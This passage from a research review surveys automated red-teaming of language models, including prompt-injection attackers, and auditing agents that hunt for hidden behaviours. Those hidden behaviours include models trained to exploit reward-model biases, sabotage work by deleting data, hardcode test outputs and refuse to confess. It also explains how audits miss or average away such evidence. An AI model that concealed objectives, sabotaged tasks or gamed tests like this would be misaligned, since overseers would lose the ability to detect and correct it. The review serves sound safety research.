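| Assigned goals, several attempts, style rewarded | 79% | 0.14 | 0.48 |

The new methods succeeded somewhat less often but produced much more varied attacks. Novelty rewards did worse on both success and variety, although their success rate varied widely between runs. Beutel and colleagues found that attacks from models trained with novelty rewards looked fairly uniform to a human reader, despite their higher scores.

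However, the attacker mostly ignored its assigned goals, achieving them in 15% of cases with single attempts and only 3% with several attempts. The success score averaged a score for reaching the goal and a score for producing any unsafe content, so an attacker could earn half of it with unsafe content unrelated to the goal. Much of the measured variety must therefore come from something other than the different goals.

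A second task used prompt injection, in which the attacker hides instructions in material that the target reads, such as a web page. The attacker could succeed only by reaching the goal. Trained attackers succeeded in 32% to 42% of cases, compared with 2% for untrained ones, and their attacks were almost as varied (0.20 to 0.21, compared with 0.23). Generating goals first seems to work well when the reward depends on them.

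### Penalties for strategies already found

Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, from the research organisation Transluce and three universities, train a series of proposers. Given a desired output y, each writes a prompt x that should make the target produce it. The reward in round i is

log p_target(y | x) − λ log p_earlier(x | y),

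where p_earlier is the average of the proposers from earlier rounds. A prompt that an earlier proposer would readily have written therefore loses reward.

In a test with harmless text from the web, most of the first proposer's prompts were instructions for the target to repeat the desired words. Later proposers used other methods, such as writing the beginning of a passage that naturally continued with those words. The best prompts from all four rounds combined also worked better than the best from the first round alone.

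On harmful requests, the first round alone had a success rate of 98% and an entropy of 0.299. The three later rounds had success rates of 80% to 88% and entropies between 0.287 and 0.551. All four rounds together had a success rate of 98% and an entropy of 2.079. So the proposer in each round was still narrow, and the variety came from combining the rounds.

The size of that increase is hard to interpret. In the test with web text, the combined entropy is the average of the four rounds. The same average here would be 0.38, so the figure of 2.079 must come from a different calculation. Entropy and the penalty also depend on the probability of the exact wording, which can change while the strategy stays the same. The examples Li and colleagues print from the first two rounds use the same kind of role play.

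For false claims about the world, the first round succeeded on 83.7% of topics with 25 attempts per topic. Three rounds together succeeded on 93%, but with 75 attempts per topic, so the extra attempts alone would probably have produced some of the gain. Rounds after the first few added little.

### Categories of user query

Even a varied set of attacks may contain nothing that an ordinary user would type. In *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character*, Rahn, Qi and colleagues (2026) therefore search for categories of query instead of single prompts. Each category is a short description, such as "The query is in Chinese. The query asks about family roles." One model writes the categories, and another writes 16 realistic queries for each. The target model answers them, and a reward model scores how badly each answer violates a principle such as "The assistant should not be sexist".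 The category's score is the average across its answers.

They compare two search methods:

- **Category-level reinforcement learning** trains the model that writes the categories. The model that writes the queries stays fixed, so the search can't turn a category into a single well-tuned prompt.
- **Query-category iteration** involves no training. It keeps the five worst query-answer pairs found so far and asks a language model what the queries have in common. It then tests queries that share only some of those features, along with queries from random categories.

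Each method could send up to 102,400 queries to the target. The best category scored 11.7 with reinforcement learning, 10.9 with iteration and 2.9 with random sampling when the target was Llama-3.1-8B and the principle was against advocating AI supremacy. Reinforcement learning and iteration both beat random sampling in every setting tested. Iteration needed fewer queries than reinforcement learning to find bad categories, but its final score was usually slightly lower.

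Some of the categories are surprising because ordinary queries trigger them. When asked in Chinese for a casual essay about the Spring Festival, Claude Sonnet 4 produced one that described its own childhood memories. A search for prompts that break a model's safeguards would be unlikely to find this failure.

Reinforcement learning and iteration also narrowed their searches. Reinforcement learning kept adding conditions to its categories, sometimes ten or more, and the queries within a category became more alike. Iteration quickly settled on an area that depended heavily on its random start, so Rahn and colleagues ran 15 separate searches in parallel. Their main comparison scores only the best category from each run, so it measures how fast a method finds one serious failure but not how many different ones it finds.

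A category may also be narrower than the weakness behind it. One category consisted of Russian queries asking for a set number of drawbacks of Paris for tourists. About 29% of the replies violated the principle against racism, some by complaining about "aggressive migrants". The rate fell when the researchers changed the language, the city or any other condition, so the search had found a local peak. A developer who fixed only that category might leave most of the problem in place.

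*Chunky Post-Training* (2026) describes a similar tool, SURF, which searches over combinations of prompt features. It also proposes that models learn accidental links between a prompt's features and a type of answer when they train on separate datasets. Rahn and colleagues suspect that this explains many of their findings. If so, failures would depend on particular mixtures of language, format and topic, and there could be a great many of them.

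### Successes, inputs and failures

*Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications* (2026) gives a harmless example of a failure type. A user asked BMW's voice assistant to turn off a reading light and "kill the fan", and it refused, probably because "kill" sounded malicious. Suppose, using invented numbers, that three searches each run 100 tests on such an assistant.

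| Search | Failures found | Differently worded tests | Kinds of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats "kill the fan" | 95 | 1 | 1 |
| Says "kill" about the radio, the lights and so on | 90 | 100 | 1 |
| Tries many functions and ways of asking | 15 | 100 | 6 |

The first search has the highest success rate, and the second would score as high as the third on a measure of wording. The third search found the most for a developer to fix, but only the last column shows this.

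To fill in that column, someone has to decide which failures belong together. *AutoPI* (2026), which tests agents with prompt injections, uses a fixed list of techniques and defines coverage as the share of them that succeeded at least once. Coverage tends to rise with more successes, so the paper compares attackers at equal numbers of successes. The BMW study instead grouped summaries of the failures by similarity and asked an expert whether the groups were realistic. *STELLAR* (2026) grouped the assistant's answers and had people name the type of failure in each group. Both ways of grouping can reveal types of failure that nobody listed in advance.

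### Whether the judge shares the proposer's blind spots

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) notes that models now routinely write the attacks and also judge whether they succeeded. The attacking and judging models are often closely related. Perez and colleagues used versions of Gopher as the proposer, the target and the judge. Samvelyan and colleagues used Llama 2 70B both to rewrite prompts and to judge the replies. In abstractive red-teaming, the models that write categories and queries come from the same base model as the one that scores the answers.

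Related models can make the same mistakes. If neither the proposer nor the judge recognises a certain Finnish insult, the proposer is unlikely to try to elicit it, and the judge would fail to flag it if it appeared by chance. None of these studies measures how often this happens.

False alarms are easier to detect, because people can read the failures that a search reports. In a cybersecurity test by Samvelyan and colleagues, the automated judge counted every prompt against four models as successful, while human experts accepted 80% to 94%. On general safety, GPT-4 agreed with people 81% of the time, almost as often as people agreed with each other (83%). Agreement on average replies doesn't guarantee agreement on the replies a search finds, because the search favours any reply the judge scores highly, even by mistake.

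Measuring variety has a similar weakness. Rainbow Teaming assigns each prompt to a cell before writing it, so a prompt keeps its style label even if the rewriting failed. *AutoPI* labels successful attacks afterwards by what they contain, but it builds and counts attacks using the same list of techniques, so the paper includes checks for circularity. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025), which also uses a grid of risks and styles, used a separate model to judge style and found that its method still did better than the alternatives. A different judge can correct wrong labels, but it can't make up for styles missing from the list.

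Human experts who see only the failures that the search reported, as in the two studies of car assistants, don't fully solve the problem either. Reading a random sample of the replies that passed would show how often the judge misses a failure. Perez and colleagues suggest lowering the score at which a reply counts as harmful, which catches more failures but also causes more false alarms. This works only if the judge gives the missed replies at least a slightly raised score.

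## Auditing agents looking for one hidden behaviour

Red-teaming searches try to collect many kinds of failure, but an alignment audit may aim to identify only one hidden goal or habit in a model. Such an audit will fail if the agent never considers the right explanation, however carefully it tests others. In experiments, auditing agents stuck to their own early guesses in some runs and to guesses they had read in another tool's output in others.

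### How an auditing game works

Developers can't normally tell whether an audit has missed something. An auditing game solves this by testing investigators on a model with a known hidden behaviour. One group trains the model to have the behaviour, and another investigates it without knowing what the behaviour is. The first group then checks whether the investigators' report is right.

In Anthropic's original auditing game, the model learned from invented documents that reward models have about 50 unusual biases, such as scoring recipes higher when they contain chocolate. Further training taught it to exploit these biases and keep its objective secret. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams found the objective.

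Researchers can restart an agent from an identical state as often as they like, so they can measure how often it succeeds and whether a new tool raises that rate. People can't play the same game twice, because they know the answer after the first attempt.

### Fixation in the 2025 investigator

In July 2025, Anthropic tested an investigator agent on this game. The agent could chat with the model, search its training data and examine its internal activity. It solved the game in 13% of runs under realistic conditions. VentureBeat's *Anthropic unveils auditing agents to test for AI misalignment* reports 10% to 13%.

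Anthropic reports that the agent tended to fixate on early hypotheses, but doesn't say in its summary how many of the failed runs this explains. The agent also had trouble keeping track of its findings over a long investigation. Boyer (2025) adds, in the reading-group notes *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, that agents often didn't page through the results their tools returned. Some runs may therefore have failed because the agent never saw the relevant evidence, rather than because it fixated on a wrong hypothesis.

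In a transcript published by Anthropic, an agent's explanation at turn 30 was that reward-model training had given the target a commercial bias. The agent spent most of the next hundred or so turns questioning the target. At turn 126, it searched the training data, a different source of evidence, and found references to a fictional Oxford study of reward models. By turn 132, it had replaced its first explanation with one based on these documents.

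The agent then continued until turn 780. Its final report lists 139 behaviours, including ordinary habits like giving several examples when one would do. The agent also claimed there that the model had learned from coordinated fabrications on subjects as remote as beekeeping and sewing. Exploring for longer helped the agent get past its first guess but also produced many claims that someone would have to check.

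### What ten independent runs can contribute

Anthropic's remedy was to run many agents in parallel and give their findings to an outer agent, which raised the success rate to 42%. Any single run can still fixate, but the method helps if the runs fixate on different guesses and one of those guesses is right.

If each run succeeds with probability p, and the runs are independent, the chance that at least one of n runs succeeds is

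1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

The table uses p = 0.13.

| Independent runs | At least one correct report | At least two correct reports |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13% | – |
| 4 | 43% | 8% |
| 10 | 75% | 38% |

Four runs would include a correct answer about as often as the outer agent succeeded. But according to Boyer, the outer agent started with ten randomly chosen reports, which should include a correct one 75% of the time (or 65% if p is 0.10). The outer agent therefore succeeded much less often than its reports probably included a correct answer. It may also have investigated on its own, in which case not all of its successes came from the reports.

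Part of the loss arises because the outer agent has to choose between the reports' explanations. Ten reports contain 1.3 correct answers on average, so a simple majority vote would almost never work. An outer agent that accepted only explanations that appear in at least two reports could succeed at most 38% of the time. To do better, it would have to recognise a correct explanation that appears in only one report.

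This choice is harder because all the runs use the same model and tools, so many of them may make the same mistake. If seven reports give a commercial bias as the cause and one gives the invented documents, the agreement among the seven is weaker evidence than it looks, because one habit of the model could have produced all seven. These shared habits affect which of the ten reports looks most credible, but they don't change the 75% figure, since the 13% success rate already includes their effect.

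*DeepFact* (2026) gives some evidence on what a second agent can add, though it concerns fact-checking rather than model audits. Agents first checked factual claims alone, then each compared its verdicts with another agent's and revised its own. For every pair of agents, the revised verdicts were more accurate than those of the agent under review. Accuracy was similar whether the stronger agent reviewed the weaker one or the other way round, so the evidence already gathered seemed to matter more than skill at judging it. An outer agent that only reads reports is similarly limited, because it can't use results from tests that no run performed.

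Ten runs also take a lot of agent time. Boyer says each run takes three to eight hours, so each outer investigation takes 30 to 80 hours.

### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviours

AuditBench has 56 target models, whereas the 2025 game had only one. Sheshadri and colleagues made them by training Llama 3.3 70B to show one of 14 behaviours. One behaviour is praising everything Anthropic researchers write while treating other users normally, and another is becoming much more enthusiastic as a conversation goes on. Half of the models learned their behaviour from chats that demonstrate it and half from documents that describe it. Further training, in a weaker or stronger form, then taught them not to confess. After the stronger form, they confessed in only 1% to 2% of tests, according to a summary by Sheshadri and colleagues.

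The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It could write up to 25,000 tokens per run and then submit up to ten guesses. A run counted as a success if any guess matched the hidden behaviour. This scoring rule is generous because it removes most of the difficulty of choosing among answers. The researchers tested 13 sets of tools, with 16 runs per model for each set.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
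|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, user sampling or prefilling | 34.5–35.0% |
| Text completion with generated prompts | 58.0% |
| User sampling with generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Prefilling with generated prompts | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

Text completion gives the target plain text to continue, with no chat format. User sampling makes the target write the user's next message, and prefilling fixes the first words of the target's reply. These techniques helped a great deal when a second model wrote 20 or 100 varied prompts at a time, ran them all and returned the results, but none helped when the investigator had to write each prompt itself.

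The second model was also Claude Haiku 4.5, so the gain didn't come from a more capable or creative proposer. It may have come from asking for many different prompts at once, just as asking for a list of answers can produce more variety than repeatedly asking for one. The number of responses is another possible cause, because a single call could return 100 and tool outputs didn't count towards the investigator's token limit. The investigator also neglected the simpler tools, and never used plain text completion in two-thirds of the runs that offered it. Giving the agent 100 near-identical prompts would show how much of the gain depends on variety.

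The benefit was also limited to certain targets. With generated prompts, text completion reached success rates of 87% and 83% on the two groups of models that had learned from documents, the kind of text this tool prompts a model to write. On models that had learned from chats and had the stronger training against confession, no tool raised the success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points.

Results varied just as much between behaviours. The default agent identified a model's strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but it identified opposition to AI regulation in only 1 of 16 runs on one of the models with that behaviour. The average of these two success rates is 50%. If every run had a 50% chance of success, at least one of four runs would succeed 94% of the time. At the actual rates, at least one of four runs would almost always succeed on the first behaviour but only 23%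 of the time on the second, for an average of 61%. Repeating an investigation therefore helps less than the 50% average suggests, because most failures occur on the same difficult targets.

### Anchoring on another tool's findings

Petri is an Anthropic tool that uses an agent to turn short written instructions into long test conversations with a target model. In AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues ran Petri's 106 standard instructions on every target. They selected the 50 most concerning or bizarre transcripts for each target and let the investigator read them, along with summaries.

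The extra information lowered the success rate from 35.5% to 30.9%. Runs that read the summaries probed the target about a third as often as default runs. Half of these runs used their probes to test hypotheses taken from Petri, such as that the target was trying to preserve itself, which the default agent almost never suggested. Most of Petri's standard instructions concern opportunities for sabotage, which had little to do with the 14 hidden behaviours.

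This is a form of anchoring, in which the first information an investigator sees has too much influence on what it considers next. It differs slightly from the fixation in the 2025 study because the guesses came from outside. The investigator's prompt already included instructions against both problems, but instructions to keep several hypotheses active and to continue exploring even when certain of the answer weren't enough to prevent anchoring.

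The transcripts did help with some behaviours. Investigators with them identified excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for the default agent, but their successes on animal welfare fell from 60 to 37. The transcripts therefore redirected the search more than they improved it. Because these investigators also ran fewer probes, it is unclear how much of the loss came from pursuing the wrong hypotheses and how much from less testing. Showing investigators the summaries only after they have listed their own candidates might keep the benefit and reduce the anchoring.

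Steering towards honesty produced another kind of false lead. This tool alters the target's internal activity to make it more honest, but the altered models often admitted to misconduct they hadn't engaged in. Investigators then spent their effort on these false confessions.

### Recognising a behaviour and thinking of it

Sheshadri and colleagues found that several tools produced evidence that the investigator failed to use. One of the audited models cheats on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code. A tool that reads internal activity found a feature related to the input and output formats of programming contests, but the investigator then asked generic questions about puzzles and coding and never tested for the cheating. For the model that becomes more enthusiastic, Petri's summaries described the change directly, but investigators interpreted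 it as sycophancy.

An auditor who already suspects the right behaviour needs only a few tests. To check whether a model favours Anthropic researchers, the auditor can submit the same essay twice, once as an Anthropic researcher and once as someone else. Thinking of this hypothesis is much harder, because the model might treat any of countless groups differently, and ordinary conversations would give no sign of the bias. Using generated prompts for user sampling, in which the model writes the user's message, the investigator found this behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another. These models often invented a user who worked at Anthropic, which gave the investigator the idea.

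The study doesn't directly compare the difficulty of producing a hypothesis with that of checking one. Its test of evidence used a different model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, as the judge and told it the true behaviour. A better comparison would give the same investigator all 14 descriptions and ask which one fits. If its success rate rose sharply, the main difficulty would be producing the hypothesis. Checking can go wrong too, since an agent may choose tests that can't refute its guess, as in the 2-4-6 number game.

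### Three overt saboteurs

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a shortened version of the audit that Anthropic runs before it releases a model. They trained three versions of an internal Claude model to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code. They also included two versions without this training. None of the saboteurs had learned to hide from an audit.

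Petri tested all five models, with settings that generate about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 instructions. Its reports and average scores revealed only one of the three saboteurs, the one trained on the most blatant examples. A human auditor then spent up to two hours with the results and correctly classified all five models. The auditor put the probability of being a saboteur above 97% for each of the three saboteurs and below 50% for each of the other two models.

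Petri had already found the evidence against the other two saboteurs. Its summaries of individual transcripts almost always flagged the sabotage, but this information disappeared when it combined them into one report. Averages can hide rare events in the same way. If 20 of 2,000 transcripts scored 10 for misconduct and the rest averaged 3, the overall average would be 3.07, which hardly differs from that of a model with no sabotage. The human auditor found the evidence by reading the highest-scoring transcripts.

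So the automated audit failed mainly at combining results, not at searching. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues more generally that research by agents can contain systematic errors in individual results or in how the agents combine them. An outer agent that summarises parallel investigations could also lose a correct finding that appears in only one of them. Passing on the most suspicious transcripts in full, along with the summary, would reduce that risk.

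Two features of the test affect how far its results generalise. All five models misbehaved more than publicly released Claude models do, which made the saboteurs harder to pick out. If the three saboteurs had been compared with the released Claude Sonnet 4.5, the automated scores alone would have exposed them. But the auditor was asked whether each model was a saboteur, so its task was to check a given hypothesis, whereas AuditBench requires an open-ended search.

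### Implanted and naturally arising behaviours

Implanting a behaviour gives an audit a known correct answer, but the behaviour may be unusually easy to find. Sheshadri and colleagues note that this kind of narrow training changes a small and recognisable part of a model's internal activity. A behaviour that emerges gradually from ordinary training might be more diffuse. Results also differed greatly between their own models depending on how the behaviour had been implanted, so a success rate of 58% on AuditBench can't be assumed to hold for a new model.

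Anthropic argues that the target in its original game is realistic in one respect, because models are known to exploit flaws in reward models, but the researchers still chose the behaviour and designed the training. A set of implanted behaviours covers only problems that someone has thought of, so auditors can't use it to estimate how many others they would miss. Boyer reports that the 2025 investigator found that production models could generate harmful content, but it missed subtler problems such as blackmail.

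Sheshadri and colleagues scanned 11,060 of the investigator's transcripts from AuditBench for behaviours they had not implanted. In about a fifth, the target had gone on to write the user's next message. The researchers traced this to a bug in the training data, retrained the affected models and repeated their experiments. Finding this problem did not raise the main score, which counts only the implanted behaviour.

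Every target in AuditBench also has a hidden behaviour, and the investigator's instructions include this fact. The success rate therefore doesn't show how often an agent would accuse a harmless model. The saboteur audit included two harmless models, which is too few to estimate a false-alarm rate.

Models also develop serious problems that nobody implanted. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes four kinds of failure in frontier models acting as agents, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud. Such cases could make audits more realistic, but their full extent is unknown. A benchmark in *How good are slop-vestigators?* gives models the logs of an incident and compares their reports with 38 findings by human investigators, instead of with a list of implanted behaviours. The answer key therefore lacks anything those investigators overlooked.

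## Agents that explain neurons and other model parts

Some alignment auditing tools read a model's internal activity, and they help only if someone knows what that activity means. Language models now do much of the work of interpreting it. An agent looks at what activates a neuron (a single unit of a network), proposes an explanation, tests it and revises it. Agents can run many tests in a short time, but they sometimes stop at an explanation that one more test would have refuted.

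### From explanation to score

In *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023), OpenAI researchers used GPT-4 to explain the neurons of GPT-2, a much smaller model. The method has three steps:

1. GPT-4 reads passages marked with the neuron's activation on each token and writes a short explanation.
2. GPT-4 then sees only the explanation and predicts the activations on a set of passages.
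3. A score compares the predictions with the real activations. A perfect match scores 1.

The researchers did this for all 307,200 neurons. Just over 1,000 explanations (0.3%) scored at least 0.8, and the vast majority scored poorly.

These steps run once. To turn them into a loop, the researchers asked GPT-4 for possible counterexamples, measured the neuron's response to them, and had GPT-4 revise its explanation. OpenAI reports in its summary that this raised the scores but doesn't say by how much.

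A high score can also mislead. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) checked whether neurons activate on all the texts that fit their explanation and on no others. Even the GPT-4 explanations with the highest confidence had high error rates. The neurons also had little or no causal effect on how the model handled the concepts described in their explanations.

Much of the later work explains features instead of neurons. These features come from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a layer's activity as thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers hope each feature stands for one concept. The procedure is otherwise similar. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes the typical version, in which the explaining model receives examples from across the feature's range of activation.

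### Years and other four-digit numbers

Suppose a neuron responds to every four-digit number and to nothing else. An agent collects the 20 passages that activate the neuron most strongly. Most four-digit numbers in ordinary text are years, so all 20 passages contain years, and the agent's explanation is "years".

| Test sentence | Prediction from "years" | Prediction from "four-digit numbers" | Neuron |
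|---|---|---|---|
| She was born in 1962 | Active | Active | Active |
| They signed the treaty in 1815 | Active | Active | Active |
| He bought some apples | Silent | Silent | Silent |
| The repair cost 4731 dollars | Silent | Active | Active |
| The emperor fell in 476 | Active | Silent | Silent |

The sentence about the repair bill can distinguish between the two explanations because they predict different results for it. They predict the same result for sentences like the first two, so a hundred such tests would leave the odds between them unchanged, even though the agent could report a hundred successful predictions. The year 476 would also expose the mistake, but an agent that thinks only of typical years won't try it.

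Scoring on ordinary text would hardly help to tell "years" from "four-digit numbers". If nine out of ten four-digit numbers are years, years with fewer digits are rare, and the neuron is either on or off, predictions from "years" correlate at about 0.95 with the real activations. OpenAI acknowledges that high-scoring explanations may fail on unfamiliar kinds of text. "Years" would fail on a page of invoices, where many four-digit numbers are not years.

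### Functions with known answers

Nobody knows for certain what a real neuron does, so *FIND* (Schwettmann, Shaham and colleagues, 2023) tests agents on more than 2,000 functions whose behaviour is known. Some are formulas or operations on text, and others imitate neurons that respond to words about a topic, such as road transport. An agent can enter any input and see the output, and then has to describe the function. The best agent, based on GPT-4, failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately.

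GPT-4 scored 0.56 on the imitation neurons when it chose all the inputs itself, compared with about 0.33 for guessing. It scored 0.89 when it instead received ten example words, two of them related to the topic. Letting it run its own experiments after seeing the examples did not improve its score. Experiments were more useful for functions that look up facts, such as a country's capital. On these, GPT-4 scored 0.78 with experiments alone, 0.74 with examples alone and 0.92 with both.

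Schwettmann and colleagues attribute the failures to a narrow search. Agents tended to start with simple words like "apple", "dog" and "car", which reveal nothing about a neuron that responds to arachnids. This differs from fixation because the agent hasn't yet found a plausible guess to hold on to.

GPT-4 could test well once it had found an input that scored high. After "car" scored 0.98 on the road-transport function, it tried aeroplanes, boats, helicopters and submarines. Although "train" had scored only 0.13, it settled on ground transport, which is slightly too broad.

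### An agent that stopped at its best image

*A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) describes MAIA, an agent based on GPT-4V that explains neurons in image-recognition networks. MAIA often starts with the 15 images from a standard collection that most activate a neuron. It can then generate new images or edit old ones, for instance to test whether a horse with antelope horns still activates the neuron. To limit confirmation bias, it can also have a fresh copy of GPT-4V, without access to the earlier experiments, describe the images.

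To compare explanations, the researchers had another language model pick image descriptions that fit each one. They then used an image generator to make images from those descriptions and measured how strongly the images activated the neuron.

| Network | MILAN | CLIP-Dissect | MAIA | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 2.99 | 3.37 | 3.50 | 4.15 |
| DINO | 1.03 | 0.44 | 1.93 | 1.97 |
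| CLIP | 2.79 | 3.36 | 3.41 | 3.29 |

MILAN and CLIP-Dissect label neurons without running follow-up experiments. MAIA beat both on all three networks, but its lead over CLIP-Dissect was large only on DINO. The human experts, who had the same tools as MAIA, labelled only a quarter of the neurons, so small differences between their results and MAIA's are weak evidence that either is better.

When a generated image activated a neuron more strongly than any image in the collection, MAIA sometimes assumed that this one image defined the neuron. In the example that Shaham and colleagues show, the image was an underwater scene, and MAIA stopped experimenting and gave a label that fitted only that scene. They call this confirmation bias but don't report how often it happened.

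The instructions may have contributed. MAIA's prompt included instructions to propose several hypotheses and test all of them, but also to update them only when an image produced a higher activation than earlier ones. It also called for very specific descriptions, such as "dogs running on the grass" instead of "dog". The experiment log could include a reminder to continue if activations were below a threshold based on the collection's images, and an image with a record activation would remove that reminder. If MAIA stopped at that point, it was partly following its instructions.

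### How often models try to refute a guess

Games based on Wason's 2-4-6 task show fixation more clearly because they record the model's guess before each test. Jhaveri and colleagues had 11 models play for up to 45 rounds. Without special instructions, only 12% to 42% of the models' tests were cases that their guess ruled out, a ratio of 0.14 to 0.72 incompatible tests for every compatible one. In Wason's study, the ratio was 1.79 for people whose first announced rule was correct and 0.24 for the others.

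Models with higher ratios solved more games, but other abilities matter too. When Qwen3-32B reasoned before answering, its ratio fell from 0.50 to 0.14, yet its success rate rose from 33% to 41%.

Changing the instructions gives better evidence about cause. Jhaveri and colleagues tried two methods that psychologists had developed for people. In "Think in opposites", the player is told to reverse a property of the last triple, for example by testing a falling sequence after a rising one. In the "dual goal" version, the player looks for two rules, called DAX and MED, where MED covers everything that DAX excludes. A triple that breaks the DAX rule is then labeled "MED" instead of "no", so it becomes an example of the MED rule.

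| Average success rate | Ordinary instructions | Think in opposites | Dual goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six models with reasoning | 42% | 55% | 57% |
| Five models without reasoning | 19% | 25% | 13% |

The instructions therefore helped models that could reason about them first, while the dual goal seems to have confused the others.

Jhaveri and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3 models on tests the same models had chosen under the "opposites" instruction. The models then did about as well without the instruction as they had with it. They also improved at working out which objects switch on a machine, although prompting them directly on that task worked better.

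The smaller model even got better at correcting its mistakes in mathematics. When it could retry a problem up to five times after being told its answer was wrong, it solved 60% of the problems in a 2025 competition set, compared with 33% before the training. The larger model's gains were small enough to be due to chance.

*FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) replaced the numbers with words and tested 12 models on 100 games. For example, a player might see a bat, a seabird and a tarsier (a small primate) and guess "vertebrates" when the hidden rule is "animals". To find the rule, the player has to test something that doesn't fit that guess, such as a spider. GPT-5.2-Chat had the highest success rate (75%), and only 27% of its tests were examples that fitted its own guess. For models without extended reasoning, that share was between 66% and 82%, and the best of them solved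 41% of the games. Across all 12 models, those with a higher share tended to succeed less often (rank correlation −0.78).

GPT-5.2-Chat proposed a rule about spelling, such as that all the words start with the same letter, at some point in 92% of the games it lost. These guesses may have led it away from the answer, but lost games also last longer, which leaves more time for odd guesses.

### When a confirming test makes sense

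Both games mostly use rules that are broader than the player's first guess, which favours tests that don't fit the guess. The psychologists Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha pointed out in 1987 that this is only one of several possible situations. Bertolazzi and colleagues explain their argument using positive tests, which fit the current guess, and negative tests, which don't, like the compatible and incompatible tests in the 2-4-6 game. Which kind can refute the guess depends on how the guess is wrong.

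| Error in the guess | Example | Test that can refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Too narrow | "Vertebrates", when the rule is animals | Negative (a spider) |
| Too broad | "Contractions with n't", when a feature responds only to "can't" | Positive ("won't") |
| Partly overlapping | "Years", when a neuron responds to four-digit numbers | Negative (4731) or positive (476) |

The "can't" example comes from *SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025), which tested explanations from Neuronpedia, a public website that collects automatic explanations of features. Bills and colleagues also noticed that their own explanations tended to be too broad. Positive tests are a sensible way to find explanations that are too broad.

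Tests on tokens that fit the explanation are also efficient when a feature is rare. Suppose a feature is active on one token in a thousand, and an explanation covers equally many tokens but is right about only half of them. A random token that fits the explanation will refute it half the time, while a random token that doesn't fit will refute it about once in 2,000 tries. An agent told simply to test more negative cases could therefore waste most of its effort on unrelated text. It needs negative cases that nearly fit the explanation.

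A high share of positive tests is weak evidence of bias unless the guess is known to be too narrow. MAIA's underwater label was probably too narrow, and an image without water would have tested it better.

### Rival explanations as a remedy

A rival explanation helps the agent choose a test input that nearly fits its first explanation. For example, if the agent lists both "years" and "four-digit numbers" as explanations of a neuron, an obvious test is a four-digit price, which fits only the second.

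Han and colleagues built an agent that writes four explanations of a feature and tests each one until the agent accepts it, rejects it or runs out of turns. They compared the agent's explanations with Neuronpedia's on 120 features from three language models. Generative accuracy, the share of new sentences written from an explanation that strongly activate the feature, was 0.59 for the agent and 0.30 for Neuronpedia, averaged over the models and layers. Predictive accuracy, the correlation between predicted and real activations, differed less, at 0.71 for the agent and 0.64 for Neuronpedia.

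The larger gain is in generative accuracy, which can't show that an explanation is too narrow. "Years" would score close to 1 because nearly every sentence written to contain a year would activate the neuron. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of rival explanations, since Neuronpedia's explanations involve no follow-up experiments. When Han and colleagues varied the number of initial explanations, predictive accuracy was 0.648 with five, 0.664 with ten and 0.667 with fifteen. They note that the additional explanations were often redundant, much like the later research ideas in the study by Si and colleagues.

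The agent in Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) tests every explanation on 12 texts that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that shouldn't, then ranks the explanations on seven measures. After up to four rounds of revision, a revised explanation ranked above the original for 64% of features with GPT-4o mini, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet.

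These rates are less impressive than they look because up to four revised explanations compete with one original. If all five were equally good and their ranks independent, a revised one would come first 80% of the time. If the four revisions were almost identical, the figure would be closer to 50%. In one published case, the four revisions were close variants that all mentioned informal French in discussions of technical problems. They corrected the original, which had missed that the feature responds to French, but they gave the agent few distinct alternatives to choose between.

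MAIA also had a list of hypotheses and still fixated, so a list isn't enough if the agent can stop before testing everything on it. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) likewise relies on prompting the agent to test every hypothesis. Han and colleagues' loop enforces more of this testing because each explanation has its own status. But nobody has compared how often the same agent fixates when it has one hypothesis and when it has several, with the same number of tests. The functions in FIND would suit this experiment.

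Comparing an agent's explanations with those of human experts is a less reliable alternative. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026), which studies explanations of how model parts work together on a task, found that the experts' explanations can be subjective or incomplete. A language model may also have memorised the published answer, and a match would then be weak evidence of how well it searched.

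### Whether one explanation is enough

Some units respond to several unrelated things. If a neuron responds to both trains and musical instruments, a correct explanation must include both, so an agent that treats them as competing explanations and keeps only one makes a mistake. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's agent reports several explanations when they differ in meaning but perform about equally well.

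This rule can also cause the opposite error. An agent might accept both "years" and "prices in the thousands" for the four-digit neuron and conclude that it responds to two separate things. Han and colleagues list a feature with two explanations, one about the word "amnesty" and another about "Darmstadt", "hamstring" and "Armstrong". These may be separate concepts, or the feature may detect a spelling pattern that the agent never proposed. Finding two equally good explanations is therefore a reason to look for a third that covers both.

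Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders because the concepts a network uses may not correspond to single neurons. But Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a model's computation can be described as sparsely with neurons as with sparse autoencoder features. They also note that some neuron-based descriptions are interpretable.

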